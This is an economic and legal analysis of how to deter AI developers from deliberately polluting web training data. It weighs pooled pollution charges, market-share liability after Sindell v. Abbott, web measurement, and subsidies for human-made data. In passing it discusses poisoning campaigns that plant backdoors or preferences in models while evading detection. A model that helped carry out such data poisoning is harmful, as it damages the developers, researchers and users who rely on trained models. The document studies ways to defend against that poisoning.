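Charging every developer for the full damage deters pollution because no polluter can pass most of the cost on to the others. Suppose there are five developers, each unit of pollution does $1 million of damage, and one developer could earn $2 million by adding three units. If the five split the cost of the damage equally, that developer's share would rise by only $0.6 million, so it would pollute. If each had to pay for all the damage, its charge would rise by $3 million, so it would not. If it polluted anyway, the five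 would together pay $15 million for $3 million of damage, but the excess is needed to give each of them the right incentive.

A fixed penalty for missing the target deters a developer if polluting would raise its expected penalty by more than it would gain. The developer in the earlier example would gain $30 million from pollution. If its campaign would raise the chance of missing the target by 20 percentage points, a penalty above $150 million would deter it. But even if no developer polluted, by-product synthetic text and outsiders might cause a miss in 10% of years. With a $150 million penalty, each innocent developer would then pay an average of $15 million a year for something it didn't do.

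Regulators can impose the charge without knowing who polluted, but they must be able to list the possible polluters. Farms along a river are easy to list, but anyone with an internet connection can post text. Segerson also acknowledges that regulators need to know what it costs to reduce pollution, how much damage pollution does and how each polluter affects the total. Nobody has that information for training data.

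A government could instead threaten to impose the charge. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied voluntary pollution reductions backed by the threat of such a tax. Whether polluters choose the cheapest way to meet the target depends on the design of the tax, including whether the government can apply it retroactively. Developers under a similar threat might voluntarily keep records of what they publish, but the threat would have little effect if nobody could measure pollution.

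### Dividing the bill by market share

Courts have sometimes made companies pay without proof of which one caused the harm. The best-known example is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell had a tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills.

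Under an older California rule, when two hunters had both fired carelessly towards the victim, each was liable unless he could show that his shot had not caused the injury. The court could not simply extend this rule to DES, because Sindell had sued only a handful of the 200 manufacturers and the one responsible might not be among them.

The court decided, by four votes to three, that Sindell could sue if the defendants together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each defendant would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after she was born.

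The dissenting judges objected that a company could have to pay even if it had probably played no part in the injury. The majority answered that, across many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused. The dissenters also complained that the majority never defined a "substantial" share.

Market-share liability doesn't work for deliberate pollution. Every manufacturer in the DES case had sold the drug, whereas perhaps only one developer polluted the training data. A developer's share of the market for AI models is weak evidence of whether it was the polluter, and dividing damages by market share would make innocent developers pay for a competitor's misconduct.

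Market-share liability would also deter poorly. Suppose developers A, B and C have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. C secretly earns $30 million from pollution that costs a university $100 million. Even if the university always proves that somebody polluted, C pays only its 20% share, or $20 million, and keeps a profit of $10 million. Its two rivals pay the other $80 million, which may also help C compete against them.

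The rule makes more sense if investigators prove that several developers polluted but cannot tell their texts apart. Those companies would resemble the careless hunters, since each has done something wrong. A court could then require each to show that its text did not cause the harm.

Sindell also argued that the manufacturers were jointly responsible because they had followed the same industry standards. The court rejected this, partly because there were so many manufacturers. It contrasted them with the six blasting-cap manufacturers in an earlier case, who had delegated some safety work to their trade association. A few large AI developers with a shared forum look more like the blasting-cap manufacturers, but sharing a forum would not show that they jointly controlled the risk of pollution.

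It is still unclear how well existing liability law suits AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and that responsibility is spread among developers, application builders and users. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests pooled liability to complement ordinary lawsuits, modelled on the US system for cleaning up toxic sites. It cites the US vaccine fund, which pays about 60% of its awards through settlements without a finding that a vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could help universities retrain damaged models, but it would deter polluters only if their contributions rose when they polluted.

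### Measuring pollution on the web

Segerson's charge requires a neutral measurement of total pollution, and victims suing under a market-share rule would at least have to prove that pollution had harmed them. A public body could train the same small model on each new web crawl and track its performance. Developers should not measure the pollution themselves, because they could exaggerate the damage to raise their competitors' payments or hide it to reduce their own.

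This test would miss the most realistic campaigns, because backdoors and planted preferences may barely change a model's average performance. The charge would respond mainly to a general decline in performance.

Even a general decline in data quality would be hard to interpret, because ordinary use of models also produces synthetic text. If the charge depended on the share of pages with model-written text, which is growing quickly, every developer would soon have to pay, even if nobody had deliberately polluted the data. If it depended on false statements instead, inspectors would still have to separate deliberate errors from ordinary mistakes.

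A regulator could exempt text that carries a valid watermark and count only harmful unmarked text. A polluter would then have to choose between leaving its mark on the text, which would help investigators, and publishing unmarked text, which would raise its own charge. But the polluter could get an exempt mark by using a competitor's model, and the regulator would still count errors by human writers.

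The charges seem more reasonable as a way to pay for the side effects of ordinary AI use. A company whose popular model fills the web with careless text creates problems for others even if it means no harm. A modest charge, applied whether or not the company had done anything wrong, could pay for better filters and archives of older human writing.

### Small firms and open-weight developers

A fixed penalty of $150 million would ruin a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue, but it would be less than 1% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion. Segerson's scheme allows different penalties for different polluters, but to deter a firm, the penalty must be based on how much the firm's pollution affects the total and what the firm stands to gain, not on what it can afford. A small company can post a harmful dataset as easily as a large one, so a penalty it could survive might not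 deter it.

Excluding small companies from liability would protect them, but a large developer could then pay one of them to publish the text, and the small company would owe nothing. Market-share liability at least limits a small company's damages to its share of the market, though it could still face serious legal costs.

Open-weight developers cannot see who runs their models or what those people publish. Under Segerson's charge, they would pay for text that they could not prevent. They could stop publishing new models, but that would not affect copies already in use.

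They would also struggle to defend themselves under a market-share rule. A developer that released its first model after the polluted pages appeared could show that no outsider had used it to write them, but for models released earlier, it would have no logs of private use. Its market share would also be hard to calculate, since one downloaded copy might produce a single page or millions. Either scheme could therefore discourage companies from sharing models with researchers, while having little effect on a polluter that already had a copy.

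### Paying for trustworthy data

Rewarding good data avoids punishing innocent companies. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov (2026), in *The Economics of Model Collapse*, analyses a market in which data producers sell to companies that train models. The contamination ratio, ρ, is the share of synthetic content in the data, weighted by volume. The analysis assumes that model quality falls as ρ rises and that human-made data then becomes more valuable. It also assumes that buyers can tell where data came from. Its recommended subsidy for each unit of human-made data is

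s* = KL(q‖p) / 2κ

where p is the distribution of human-made data, q is that of the models' output, and KL measures how far q has drifted from p. The constant κ is the weight given to the harm from model collapse. With κ = 0.85, the value used in the simulations, and a drift of 0.34, the subsidy is 0.2. Doubling κ to 1.7 would halve it to 0.1 if the drift stayed the same.

This is strange, because one would expect a larger subsidy when collapse does more harm. The paper only sketches its derivation, so the formula should be treated with caution until other economists have checked it.

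The simulations involve 1,024 data producers, 16 companies training models and ten generations of models. The subsidy reduces contamination from 0.41 to 0.22 and lowers model quality by about 1%. Requiring producers to disclose where their data came from reduces contamination to 0.28 and should cost less to run, according to the paper. The starting point of 0.41 is for a market that already pays producers according to how much their data improves the models. With unregulated scraping, which is closer to how developers use the web, contamination is 0.78.

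Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov acknowledges that the model leaves out producers who disguise where their data came from. A polluter could label machine-written tutorials as human work and collect the subsidy. It could also hire people to write the mistakes. The label would then be true, and the subsidy would help pay for the pollution.

A subsidy could still make pollution less effective by increasing the supply of good data. That would help against a general decline in model quality, but much less against a backdoor, which doesn't depend on the share of bad text in the training data.

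Buyers could also reward data for its quality instead of its origin. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) proposes paying contributors according to how closely their data matches everyone else's in a statistical test. If the others submit genuine data, a contributor earns the most, or close to it, by doing the same. The method is meant for marketplaces and data-sharing groups, where somebody can calculate each contributor's reward. It would probably be less effective against a polluter that wants to damage a rival, since the polluter may value the damage far more than the reward. Tutorials with subtle mistakes might also match genuine ones closely enough to earn the reward.

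A marketplace could hold back payment for a year and cancel it if buyers found deliberate errors. It would not need to know which company was behind the account. This would discourage people who sell bad data for money, but losing a few thousand dollars would not deter a developer that expected to gain $30 million.
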